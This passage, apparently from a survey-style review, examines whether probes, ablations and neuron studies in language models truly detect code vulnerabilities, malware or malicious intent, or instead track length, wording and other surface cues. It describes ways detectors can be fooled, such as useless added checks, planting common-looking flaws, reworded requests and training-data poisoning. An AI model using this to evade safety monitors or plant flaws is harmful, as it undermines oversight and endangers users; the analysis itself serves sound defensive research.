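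A more direct test would be to add a useless bounds check to a vulnerable function and see whether the model then labels it safe. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that attackers could do this, but they did not try it. The result is hard to predict, because Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned detector seemed to treat added checks as signs of risk.

### Function length as another explanation

Al Atiiq and colleagues use equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions but do not report pairing each vulnerable function with its fix. Ding and colleagues explain that PrimeVul's benign functions include the fixed versions and every unchanged function from the same commits. Benign functions outnumber vulnerable ones by about 33 to 1, so at most about 3% of them can be fixes, and a random sample of 236 would contain about seven. The safe and vulnerable groups therefore probably differ in many ways besides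 the flaws.

Length is the most obvious difference between vulnerable and safe functions. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) divided PrimeVul's training functions by length into five roughly equal groups. Only 0.27% of the shortest functions, with up to 79 tokens, are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest, with at least 661. About 3% of all training functions are vulnerable, so roughly 62% of the vulnerable ones must be in the longest group. The typical vulnerable function therefore has more than 660 tokens, while the typical safe one has between 161 and 300.

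A difference this large could produce the negative head scores without any safety detectors. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens has a maximum weight of $1/n$ and an entropy of $\ln n$. For functions of a few hundred tokens, the maximum weights are tiny, so the score is approximately

$$I \approx -0.5\,\ln\frac{n_V}{n_S}$$

A head that spread its attention evenly would score about −0.49, the same as the top-ranked head, if the vulnerable functions were 2.7 times as long as the safe ones. Real heads do not spread their attention evenly, and the figure for the top-ranked head shows sharp peaks on safe code. But the calculation shows that the score needs to be corrected for length before its sign can be used as evidence about safeguards.

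Length could also explain the large difference in how many units are active. Al Atiiq and colleagues counted about 25,000 to 220,000 active units for vulnerable functions, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones, and interpret the difference as more intensive computation. An activation in this model has only 2,304 numbers, so the counts probably add up active units over many tokens. Longer functions would then have higher counts even if every token activated the same number of units. Al Atiiq and colleagues also compared the overall size of the activations and found the two groups generally indistinguishable in layers 4 to 23, which include all four layers in the ablation tests.

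The paper does not control for length, such as by matching functions by length or dividing the counts by the number of tokens. Selecting only correctly classified functions could increase the difference in length, because language models tend to detect flaws better in longer functions, as *SoK* (2025) reports for C, C++ and Java.

### Interpreting a fall from 100%

The baseline accuracy in the table is 100% because Al Atiiq and colleagues ran the ablations only on functions that Gemma-2-2b had already classified correctly. The percentages in the table are consistent with a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these were all the correct answers among the original 472, the model had classified 35% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the safe ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 65%. Figures from Bian and colleagues imply that flagging every function with at least 661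 tokens as vulnerable would be about 72% accurate on a random, balanced sample from PrimeVul.

Selecting only correct answers also excludes any wrong answers that removing a component would have corrected. In addition, a small shift in the model's scores can greatly change how many functions it flags. Suppose its scores for vulnerable functions follow a normal distribution and 35% of them are above its threshold. Lowering every score by about half a standard deviation would halve the number of vulnerable functions it flags, just as removing the 20 neurons did, but the model would still rank flawed functions above safe ones as well as before.

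Removing layer 10 seems mostly to make the model answer "safe" more often, since it then cleared nearly everything. That doesn't explain the result for layer 11. A model that only answered "safe" more often would still clear all the safe functions in this sample, but with layer 11 removed, the model failed on 35% of them. It may have begun to call them vulnerable, or it may have stopped giving usable answers. Al Atiiq and colleagues do not report these outcomes separately, so the fall from 100% to 6% could partly reflect general damage to the model. They also ablated only layers 6, 7, 10 and 11, so removing other layers might be just as harmful.

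Their patching experiment covered more layers but had a similar problem. They averaged the activations of safe functions and inserted the average into the model's runs on vulnerable ones. The verdict changed to "safe" in fewer than 20% of cases when they patched layers 0 to 9, and in over 45% at layer 14. This suggests the middle layers matter for the verdict. But an average over unrelated safe functions includes everything typical of them, so the experiment does not separate safety from other differences between the two groups.

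The 20 neurons are the most specific finding, because they make up less than 0.2% of the layer. Al Atiiq and colleagues chose them by subtracting each neuron's average activation on safe functions from its average on vulnerable ones. They don't describe testing the selected neurons on a separate set of functions or comparing them with 20 random neurons from the same layer. The comparison matters because a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its importance. When Eswar and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by average activation and removed the lowest 30%, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to about 140,000. When they ranked neurons by their contribution to the output instead, removing the lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 98.

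There is still some reason to think the 20 neurons would have more effect than random ones. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that removing individual random SAE features from Gemma-2-2B almost never had a substantial effect on the predictions it measured. But those were single features rather than groups of 20 neurons. Even if removing Al Atiiq and colleagues' neurons had more effect than removing random ones, the neurons could still be tracking length.

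### Neurons that affect malware verdicts

In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons involved in recognising malicious Python packages. They used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign packages and three general models tuned to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they identified neurons that help or hinder detection, then changed the strength of those neurons.

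Amplifying the helpful neurons while suppressing the others could increase accuracy. Doing the reverse made the predictions collapse towards a single class. The effects varied greatly in size and consistency between models, and Dao and colleagues conclude that each model represents malware detection differently. A set of neurons found in one model is therefore unlikely to provide a general way to build a detector.

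These experiments go further than a probe, because changing the neurons changes the verdict. But neurons can affect a verdict without containing any knowledge of malware. Suppose a model answers "malicious" when

$$s(x) + b > 0$$

where $s(x)$ depends on the package and $b$ is a bias towards one answer. Neurons that contribute to $s$ help the model distinguish packages, while neurons that contribute only to $b$ make one answer more likely for every package. A large enough change in $b$ produces a collapse towards one class, even if $s$ stays exactly the same.

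The improvement in accuracy is also ambiguous, because a model can become more accurate by answering "malicious" more often, without getting better at recognising malware. Suppose a model flags 50% of malicious packages and 2% of benign ones, so its accuracy on equal numbers of each is 74%. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, raising $b$ by 0.8 standard deviations increases these rates to 79% and 11%, and the accuracy to 84%. The AUROC stays at 0.93 because the packages are still ranked in the same order.

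Comparing the AUROC before and after the intervention would distinguish the two explanations, since changing $b$ alone cannot affect the AUROC. Another test is to ask the model whether the package is benign, which swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no". Neurons that simply favour "yes" would then push the verdict in the opposite direction. Researchers could also apply the same intervention while the model answers unrelated yes-or-no questions.

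Even if the neurons did improve the ranking, they could be responding to the function names that Guo and colleagues used to screen packages for the PyPI Malregistry. Dao and colleagues took their malware from that registry. A model can also classify a package correctly without precisely identifying what makes it harmful. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), GPT-4.1 separated malicious from benign packages with an F1 of about 0.99, but its performance fell by about 41% when it had to identify the specific malicious indicators.

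### Where a flaw is readable and where it has an effect

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared probing and ablation on the same heads. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write many Python programs for each task, labelled each program with the static analyser CodeQL, and paired safe programs with vulnerable ones. The pairs cover five weakness types: path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection, improper certificate validation and unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data).

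Linear probes on the activations of whole layers were 71% to 87% accurate, depending on the weakness. The most accurate probe was on a layer between 9 and 11 for four of the weaknesses and on the last layer for certificate validation. These scores may be somewhat too high, since Yan and Yao describe splitting the data by pair, which could put programs for the same task in both the training and validation data.

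Probes were also trained on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. For certificate validation, the probes on 960 heads reached at least 65% accuracy. For path traversal, none did, even though probes on whole layers worked. The information about path traversal may be spread over many heads, or it may come from the blocks of neurons.

To find out which heads affect the code that the model writes, Yan and Yao set one head's output to zero at a time. They then measured how much more probable the model considered the safe program than the vulnerable one, averaged over tokens:

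$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{T_s}\log P(\text{safe program}) - \tfrac{1}{T_v}\log P(\text{vulnerable program})$$

Here $T_s$ and $T_v$ are the numbers of tokens in the two programs. Dividing by them keeps length alone from making a program look less probable. If $\delta$ falls when a head is removed, that head normally pushes the model toward safe code.

A head's probe accuracy was almost useless for predicting the effect of removing it. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.07 to 0.02 across weakness types. The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, so checking only the best few probes would have missed it.

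However, the correlation covers only the 256 heads, out of 1,024, that had the best probes for each weakness. The heads Yan and Yao didn't test could have weaker effects on average, which would make the correlation across all heads stronger, or they could include the most influential head. For path traversal, every head's probe was below 65%, so the ranking may be mostly noise.

The choice of heads also mattered when Yan and Yao tried to make the model write safer code by shifting the heads' outputs along the average difference between safe and vulnerable programs. For cross-site scripting, this reduced the share of flawed programs from 54.9% to 17.6% when they chose heads by the ablation test, but only to 52.9% when they chose them by probe accuracy. Shifting random sets of heads had no effect. For unsafe deserialisation, both methods worked, lowering the share from 64.7% to 19.6% with the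 ablation test and 23.5% with probe accuracy. The exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain because Yan and Yao selected the best settings on the same questions they used for these scores, and each of the two types had only 51 questions.

A probe can therefore be a useful detector even if it reads a head that has little influence on the output. Removing one head at a time can also miss heads that matter, because two heads may perform the same function and each can compensate when the other is removed. The influential heads in this experiment affect how Llama writes code, and the model may rely on different ones when a user asks whether a finished program is safe.

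## Separating danger from length, style and general code quality

Ablation doesn't reveal what a component represents, so to learn what a detector responds to, researchers have to hold constant the properties that usually accompany danger or vary them separately.

### Surface cues and their controls

| Surface cue | Why it can predict the label | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Vulnerable functions tend to be long, while fixes usually add code | Remove the effect of length from the activations, or compare functions of equal length |
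| Project | Some projects have many more recorded flaws than others | Keep each project entirely in the training set or the test set |
| Author's style and topic | Flawed and safe examples may come from different programmers or kinds of software | Train and test on a flawed function and its own fix |
| Names of variables and library calls | Certain names occur more often in code with recorded flaws | Rename them without changing behaviour, and compare with a classifier that sees only word counts |
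| Complexity | Functions with many branches and variables have more recorded flaws | Compare with a classifier that sees only measures of complexity |
| Added check | Many fixes insert a condition | Test on fixes that remove code and on edits unrelated to security |

Each control leaves other cues in place. Splitting by project doesn't remove length as a cue, because length works equally well in a new project. Matched pairs still differ in whatever the fix changes, so the edit objection still applies to them.

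Names are harder to control. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) proposes renaming variables and library calls in the test code, without altering its behaviour, and checking whether a detector's performance changes. Variables are easy to rename, but renaming a library call usually requires a wrapper or an alias, which adds code.

### Control tasks with random labels

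A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a way to measure this for probes on language. They gave each word a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does almost as well on this control task as on the real task, its score on the real task is weak evidence of what the model represents.

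To test whether a vulnerability probe can recognise projects, a researcher could toss a coin for each project and give all its functions the resulting label. The training and test sets would both include functions from every project. A high test score would show that the probe can recognise projects, and that a random split of the real data would therefore be unsafe.

Labelling each function independently at random is a weaker test. Nothing connects the training labels to the test labels, so the probe should score at chance even if the real data contains many shortcuts. Cichoń and Dmitruk's run with shuffled labels can therefore expose a faulty evaluation, but it can't show that their probe tracks danger.

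Melo and colleagues argue that their experiments satisfy Hewitt and Liang's requirement "by construction", because they compare code within one language and one weakness type. This removes language and weakness type as cues, but the comparison uses no random labels, so it doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise.

### Removing the effect of length

Residualising means predicting each number in an activation from the function's length and keeping only the part that length does not predict. For the $j$-th number $h_j$ and a function of $n$ tokens, the researcher fits a straight line and subtracts it:

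$$r_j = h_j - (\alpha_j + \beta_j n)$$

The probe then uses the residuals $r_j$ instead of $h_j$. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, fits a separate line for each of 2,560 numbers. He fits the lines on the training data alone and refits them for every train–test split, so the test data cannot influence the correction.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is twice the function's length in hundreds of tokens. The second equals the first, plus 1 if the function is flawed.

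| Function | Length (hundreds of tokens) | First number | Second number | First residual | Second residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B, flawed | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, safe | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| D, flawed | 4 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.2 |

Before the correction, both numbers have an AUROC of 0.75, the same as length alone. The best-fit line for the first number has a slope of 2 and fits exactly, so every residual is zero and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The best-fit line for the second has a slope of 2.2. Its residuals are positive for both flawed functions and negative for both safe ones, so the AUROC rises to 1.

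In the example, the flaw added exactly 1 to the second number, but the average residuals of flawed and safe functions differ by only 0.8. Flawed functions are longer here, so subtracting the line also subtracts part of the flaw's effect. A lower score after residualising may therefore mean that the correction removed some genuine signal.

Melo and colleagues describe fitting separate regressions for vulnerable and secure functions, which can avoid this loss if they subtract only each line's slope term. If they also subtracted the intercepts, the average residual would be zero in both groups and the difference between them would disappear. Separate lines are also a problem on test data, because choosing the right line for a function requires knowing its label. Their length-controlled AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66 suggests that length explains little of their single-function result, but that depends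 on how they applied the correction.

A linear correction for length also misses nonlinear effects. If an activation value rises with the logarithm of length, some information about length will remain after the correction. Researchers can check how much this matters by training flexible classifiers on length alone and comparing their scores with the probe's.

### Evidence from trained detectors

Researchers suspected that vulnerability detectors rely on such cues before the work on probes began. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) fine-tuned six existing language models, all designed or adapted for code, to detect vulnerabilities. To test the models, they rewrote the test functions in 11 ways that left the flaws in place, such as renaming parameters, inserting code that never runs and adding comments.

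On average, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on one dataset and F1 fell by 4.3 points on another. Applying the same rewrite to the training data recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Applying a different rewrite lowered the scores further, so the models had learned to handle particular changes rather than to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

The average losses are modest, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence. Risse and Böhme collected 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and half the patched versions. On average, models trained on the ordinary dataset did worse than random guessing at telling the two apart. Wrong labels account for some of the difficulty, since Risse and Böhme could confirm a flaw in only 68 of 100 sampled functions labelled vulnerable. Even so, a model that had learned to recognise flaws should have done better than chance on the correctly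 labelled pairs.

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) tested how well vulnerable functions can be detected from syntactic metrics alone. They computed 23 metrics for each PrimeVul function, including the number of local variables, the nesting of loops and the number of pointer operations. A combination of standard classifiers trained on these metrics had an F1 of 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best of five fine-tuned code models, and 4.4% for random guessing. Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of the F1 from all 23 metrics.

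Two detectors can score similarly while using different information, so Weissberg and colleagues tested whether the models' internal representations encode the metrics. Linear regressions on the layer just before the output could recover most of them. For UniXcoder, the regressions explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the syntax tree's size. Giving the models the 23 metrics as additional inputs changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. The metrics therefore add little to what the models already have, but the models may also have information that the metrics don't capture. Comparing which vulnerabilities each detector finds would help to show whether they do.

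To test for a causal effect, Weissberg and colleagues applied the preceding and following commits from each function's history. They then measured how well the changes in the metrics predicted the changes in a model's output:

| Model | Parameters | Share of output changes that the metrics explain |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 42% |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 38% |
| LineVul | 125 million | 25% |
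| CodeGen 2.5 | 7 billion | about 0% |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | about 0% |

The metrics clearly matter for the small models, but the experiment does not establish that their effect is causal. A commit that adds a loop for copying data raises the code's complexity and may also introduce a real flaw, so a model that detected only the flaw would seem to respond to complexity. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden variables could inflate their estimates. Adding unused local variables would isolate the effect better, but they chose real commits to avoid unnatural code.

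They suspect that the two larger models rely on simple features outside the 23 metrics, because deeper analysis should have given them better scores than the small models. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. PrimeVul's functions often lack the context needed for a correct judgement, which would also lower the scores of a model capable of deeper analysis.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found the same pattern with an even simpler baseline. A classifier trained only on word counts, ignoring word order, performed comparably to leading detectors on three popular datasets.

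### From trained detectors to probes

A probe learns from the same kind of labels as a fine-tuned model, so it can also use any shortcut in the dataset. Weissberg and colleagues' results also suggest that a linear probe could easily read code complexity from the activations, although their models had already been fine-tuned on vulnerabilities. A probe trained on unrelated vulnerable and safe functions should therefore have to beat a code-metrics classifier, which took ten minutes to train on PrimeVul.

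The failure on patched functions does not directly apply to Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes, which ranked about 81% of pairs correctly because they were trained on pairs. In that training, a preference for long, complicated functions would usually give the wrong answer, but other shortcuts are rewarded, such as preferring the version with an extra check. The causal estimates for models with 125 million parameters are also weak evidence about probes on models with 7 billion or more, especially as the estimates were close to zero for the two models of that size.

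Results from prompted models transfer least to probes. A prompted model's tendencies come from its general training, whereas a probe learns from one labelled dataset, and Cichoń and Dmitruk found that the quality of a model's verdicts hardly predicted its probe's score. A probe won't necessarily classify every long function as vulnerable just because the model does when prompted.

### Security flaws and ordinary bugs

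Even a probe that passes these controls could be tracking poor code in general. Vulnerable functions are usually also incorrect. For example, the flawed lookup function fails on the ordinary name `O'Reilly`, even without an attacker. A detector of ordinary bugs would therefore find many vulnerabilities, but it would also flag harmless mistakes and miss code that works correctly but exposes data.

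Models do represent something about correctness. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and trained a probe on the activation of the prompt's last token to predict whether the model's program would pass its tests. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so he also removed the effect of prompt length. His paper has appeared with two sets of results:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC, earlier version | AUROC, current version |
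|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.931 | 0.881 |
| Activations with length removed | 0.911 | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.754 | 0.657 |

In both versions, the probe scores far above the length baseline. In the earlier one, Di Cicco also tried three more flexible classifiers on length alone, and none exceeded 0.754, so a nonlinear effect of length cannot explain the result. Task difficulty still could, because a probe that recognised hard tasks from their subject would predict failure well without information about any particular mistake. The model had not yet written any code, so this result is not evidence that it can detect bugs in code it reads.

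In the earlier version, Di Cicco also looked for a direction that separated successful from failed repairs, using 236 attempts by the model to fix its own code. The direction was much stronger than any he obtained by shuffling the labels, and it was fairly stable when he split the data in half. But it largely disappeared after he removed the effects of three properties of the repair prompt that differed between successes and failures. A vulnerability direction could also pass the shuffling and split-half tests and still come from a confounding property.

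*Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* (2025) is closer to vulnerability probing because it compares activations for correct and incorrect programs that address the same task. This comparison identifies a correctness signal in experiments on four models, which raises the question of whether the security signal is distinct from it.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* directly compares a model's security and correctness directions. To find the security direction, its method presents the model with two versions of a program, labeled (A) and (B), and records the activation at the answer. The direction is the average difference in activation between choosing the secure version and choosing the insecure one. The correctness direction comes from the same procedure, applied to working programs and copies with subtle bugs.

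The security directions for Python, C++ and Java were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.95. The directions for Python security and Python correctness were much less similar, at 0.02 to 0.44. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so 0.02 indicates no detectable overlap, but 0.44 is a substantial overlap.

The low similarity favours separate signals for security and correctness, but it could also come from differences between the datasets. The security examples are synthetic, whereas the correctness examples are hand-edited versions of an existing benchmark. In one security pair, the insecure version calls `os.system` and the secure version calls `subprocess.run`, so the direction may partly reflect the function names. The activations also come from a choice between two visible programs rather than from a single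 function.

The same study added the Python security direction to the models' activations while they wrote code. The table compares its effects with the similarity between the two directions:

| Model | Similarity of security and correctness | Programs that work, before → after | Working programs that are secure, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 75.9% → 78.8% | 61.5% → 61.9% |
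| Llama 2 | 0.09 | 52.9% → 53.1% | 45.8% → 50.1% |
| CodeLlama | 0.19 | 68.1% → 65.7% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| StarCoder2 | 0.30 | 73.0% → 72.9% | 56.3% → 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.44 | 80.3% → 84.4% | 60.0% → 65.0% |

In Llama 2, CodeLlama and StarCoder2, the security direction made working programs more secure without making more programs work, as expected of a direction that affects only security. In Llama 3.1, it had nearly the opposite effect, even though the cosine similarity between its two directions was close to zero. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a "security" direction affects only security.

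A simpler test for probes is to train one on security fixes and apply it to ordinary bug fixes of similar length. If it ranks buggy functions above their repaired versions as reliably as it ranks vulnerable functions above their patched versions, it is responding to bugs or edits in general. A much lower rate on ordinary bugs would be evidence that the probe detects something specific to security, provided the two sets contain similar kinds of edits.

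### Testing danger with appearance held constant

The most direct test changes whether code is dangerous while leaving its appearance almost the same. The input must also include enough of the program to show whether the code is dangerous. Risse and colleagues examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed that 151 were, but all 151 required information from outside the function for a definite judgement. That standard is strict, since a function alone can still provide evidence. A missing check, for example, makes a flaw more likely even though a caller might have done the checking. Without the decisive code, however, a probe can at best estimate the risk.

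The lookup function can be rewritten with a helper that accepts only known names:

```python
def known(name):
    return name if name in {"Ada", "Grace"} else ""

def find_user(db, name):
    name = known(name)
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

This code still looks like SQL injection, but only `Ada`, `Grace` or an empty string can reach the query. Swapping the first two lines inside `find_user` makes it exploitable, because the program then builds the query before it checks the name. Both versions have the same words, length, complexity and number of checks. A classifier based on word counts must give them the same score, but a probe that tracks danger should score the exploitable version higher.

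The opposite case starts with a query that looks safe:

```python
def q1(db, sql, name):
    return db.execute(sql, (name,))

def q2(db, sql, name):
    return db.execute(sql.replace("?", "'" + name + "'"))

def find_user(db, name):
    return q1(db, "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", name).fetchall()
```

`q1` sends the name separately from the command, while `q2` pastes it into the command. Swapping the two helpers' names makes `find_user` vulnerable without changing its text. The probe should read only the tokens of `find_user`, whose activations can still carry information from the helpers above.

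A researcher would train the probe on ordinary vulnerability data and test it on hundreds of such programs with different subjects and weaknesses. The set should include swaps that don't affect safety, to check whether the probe only responds to the order of the lines. If the probe failed, a new one trained on some of these programs could show whether the activations contained the information.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on a vulnerability probe. Lbath and Amini came close with REVA, but they removed the context around a function rather than altering it to change the correct label. Templeton and colleagues ran a similar test on their addition feature.

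## Whether any detector reads an author's intent to do harm

No probe can distinguish a deliberate flaw from an accidental one when the code and its context are identical. In the same context, the hostile programmer's copy of the flawed lookup function gets the same score as the tired programmer's. Using another layer, a larger model or an SAE does not help, because each still starts from the same input.

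A detector can at best estimate how probable it is that a flaw is deliberate. If $x$ is everything the model reads, including any text before the code, Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate}\mid x)}{P(\text{accidental}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{deliberate})}{P(x\mid \text{accidental})}\times\frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{accidental})}$$

The fraction on the far right is the odds before anyone reads the code, and the one next to it measures the evidence in the text. Suppose one flaw in 10,000 is deliberate. If attackers and careless programmers are equally likely to write the flawed lookup function, the evidence fraction is 1 and the odds stay at about one in 10,000. But hardly anyone would write the extra line that returns the whole table for the name `k7-maintenance` by mistake. If deliberate authors are 100,000 times as likely to write such a line, the odds that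 it was deliberate become about ten to one. Even then, the author may have meant no harm, because a developer could have added the line to help customers who had locked themselves out.

An attacker can avoid leaving evidence of intent by planting a flaw that careless programmers often write, which keeps the evidence fraction close to 1. Detectors that rely on hidden triggers, concealment, harmful payloads or stated purposes will therefore tend to miss the most careful attackers.

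Code can also contain evidence of good intentions. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes CREED, a tool that prompts a language model to infer what a developer believed when writing each operation. In one example, a login function returns the same generic error in two cases so that an attacker cannot learn which accounts exist. But an additional call that hashes the password could make one case slower, so the response time could reveal whether an account exists. The generic error suggests that the developer wanted to protect users, but it does not prove this, since an attacker could include the same message to make a planted leak look like an oversight.

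### Whose intent a study measures

Studies of "malicious intent" attribute it to different parties:

| Whose intent | What the model processes | What the label usually records |
|---|---|---|
| The author of existing code | A function or package | Whether the code is malicious |
| The user | A request, often in plain English | Whether the request asks for something harmful |
| The model that writes code | Its prompt, and sometimes its own output | Whether its training or a trigger leads to harmful output |

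The author of a piece of code and the user who submits it to a model can have different intents. An analyst may paste a credential stealer into a chat and ask how it works. The stealer's author wanted to do harm, but the analyst does not. If a probe gives this input a high score, it has detected something about the pasted code, and a system that blocks the analyst because of that score treats it as a judgement about the user.

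*Architectures of Error* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that AI usually introduces flaws into code without any intent, whereas people can do so by mistake or on purpose. It also points out that somebody can poison a model's training data so that the model produces vulnerable code for well-meaning users. In that case, the malicious intent belongs to a person who neither wrote the code nor requested it.

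The evidence is weakest for authors of existing code. SVEN and PrimeVul record whether a function had a flaw but not why, so a probe trained on them has no examples that distinguish accident from sabotage. The neurons that Dao and colleagues identified affect verdicts on deliberately malicious packages, but ordinary packages also do fewer dangerous things, so the neurons may be responding to dangerous operations rather than intent. A stricter comparison would use programs that perform the same operations for different purposes. For example, a backup tool and a data stealer both read a user's files and send them to a remote server. They differ in who controls the server and whether the user agreed, and the code may not reveal either.

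### Malicious requests and the words in them

Most probing work on intent studies the user's intent. Requests are easier to study than code because they often state what the user wants, but they also contain words that make them easy to classify.

*The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) tests linear probes that detect malicious prompts almost perfectly, even on new datasets. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. Guessing would give 0.5, and reversing the sign of every score would turn an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90.

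The activations therefore still separated the two groups well, but in the opposite direction to the one the probe had learned. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for an alarming word and subtracts 1 for another property that all the malicious prompts share, while benign prompts score 0. Malicious prompts score 2 with the alarming word and −1 without it, so removing the word moves them from above all the benign prompts to below them.

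The result is strong evidence that the probes depended on particular words, but weaker evidence that they did not detect intent, because removing words also removes meaning. A human reader would also not recognise a request to steal a password if "steal" and "password" were removed.

The paper's other test avoids this problem by using pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on this test. Training on such pairs, which the paper calls Contrastive Intent Probing, substantially improved the results in a preliminary pilot.

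Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, changed the meaning of malicious requests while keeping their form, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Their probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. When they also rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of the malicious datasets, which differed from that of the ordinary instructions used as benign examples. A simple classifier based on short word sequences was also 84% to 100% accurate on the original task.

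### Recognising a dangerous topic without judging the request

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) distinguishes a request's text, the user's intent, and the context, such as the user's role and authorisation. Whether a system should help depends on all three, but a probe receives only what the text expresses. A request to investigate a malicious program for an employer uses much of the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for an attack.

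To test how well probes work on this, Schwarz computed a direction for each of five models by taking the difference between the mean activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. He set a threshold intended to catch about 95% of harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to 70 new pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, same-topic pairs | Paired win-rate | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
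|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 94% | 69% |

The win-rates are high but the AUROCs are much lower, as in Melo and colleagues' work on vulnerable code. Here, the AUROCs are lower because scores also vary between topics. Other classifiers that Schwarz trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

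*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models it tested, but it compared harmful prompts with aggressively worded harmless ones from XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Schwarz's probes also did well on XSTest, where they blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts, yet they failed on the same-topic pairs. A good XSTest result therefore shows that a detector can separate harmful prompts from violently worded harmless ones, but not that it can separate malware analysis from malware deployment. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so even resistance to violent wording depends on how a researcher builds the probe.

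Schwarz also trained new classifiers on activations from the same-topic pairs. They reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs, so the earlier failure on same-topic pairs does not mean that the activations lack the necessary information. However, a classifier trained on word counts from the same pairs reached 0.955, and Schwarz found no significant gain from activations over text-only features. The pairs still differ in wording, partly because a language model drafted them, so success on them is not clear evidence that the model represents intent.

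Schwarz labels the action a request expresses, and says his labels do not describe hidden intent or real authorisation. The identical-text argument about the two programmers also applies to a penetration tester and a burglar who both type "I have permission to test this server".

The context around a request can also change what a probe can read. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction after each prompt, asking the model to classify the prompt. In Gemma, this raised the average cosine similarity between the "malicious" directions for different attack sources from 0.18 to 0.90. The instruction mattered less for Llama and Qwen, whose directions already transferred well to new sources. Researchers could put a similar instruction after a piece of code. In a left-to-right model, this cannot change the activations on the code itself, so the probe would have to read a later token.

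### From requests to code

A probe trained on malicious packages could be counting suspicious function calls, much as a prompt probe counts alarming words. But a call that deletes files does so when the code runs, whereas the word "kill" in a request may be harmless. Removing the most predictive words from malware could therefore also remove the danger, which would make a fall in the probe's score hard to interpret.

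Pairs of benign and malicious programs on the same topic would be more informative. A password manager's import tool and a credential stealer both read the passwords saved in a browser, but the import tool saves them to the user's own encrypted store, while the stealer sends them to a stranger. If code probes behave like Schwarz's prompt probes, a detector trained on malware and unrelated software would flag both programs. Tests on short English requests cannot settle whether this happens, because a long program gives a model more evidence about what happens to the passwords than a one-sentence request does, but is less likely to state a purpose.

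Google faced a related problem when it built probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that such requests closely resemble valuable defensive work and somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests. It also describes probes as fragile when the inputs differ from the training data.

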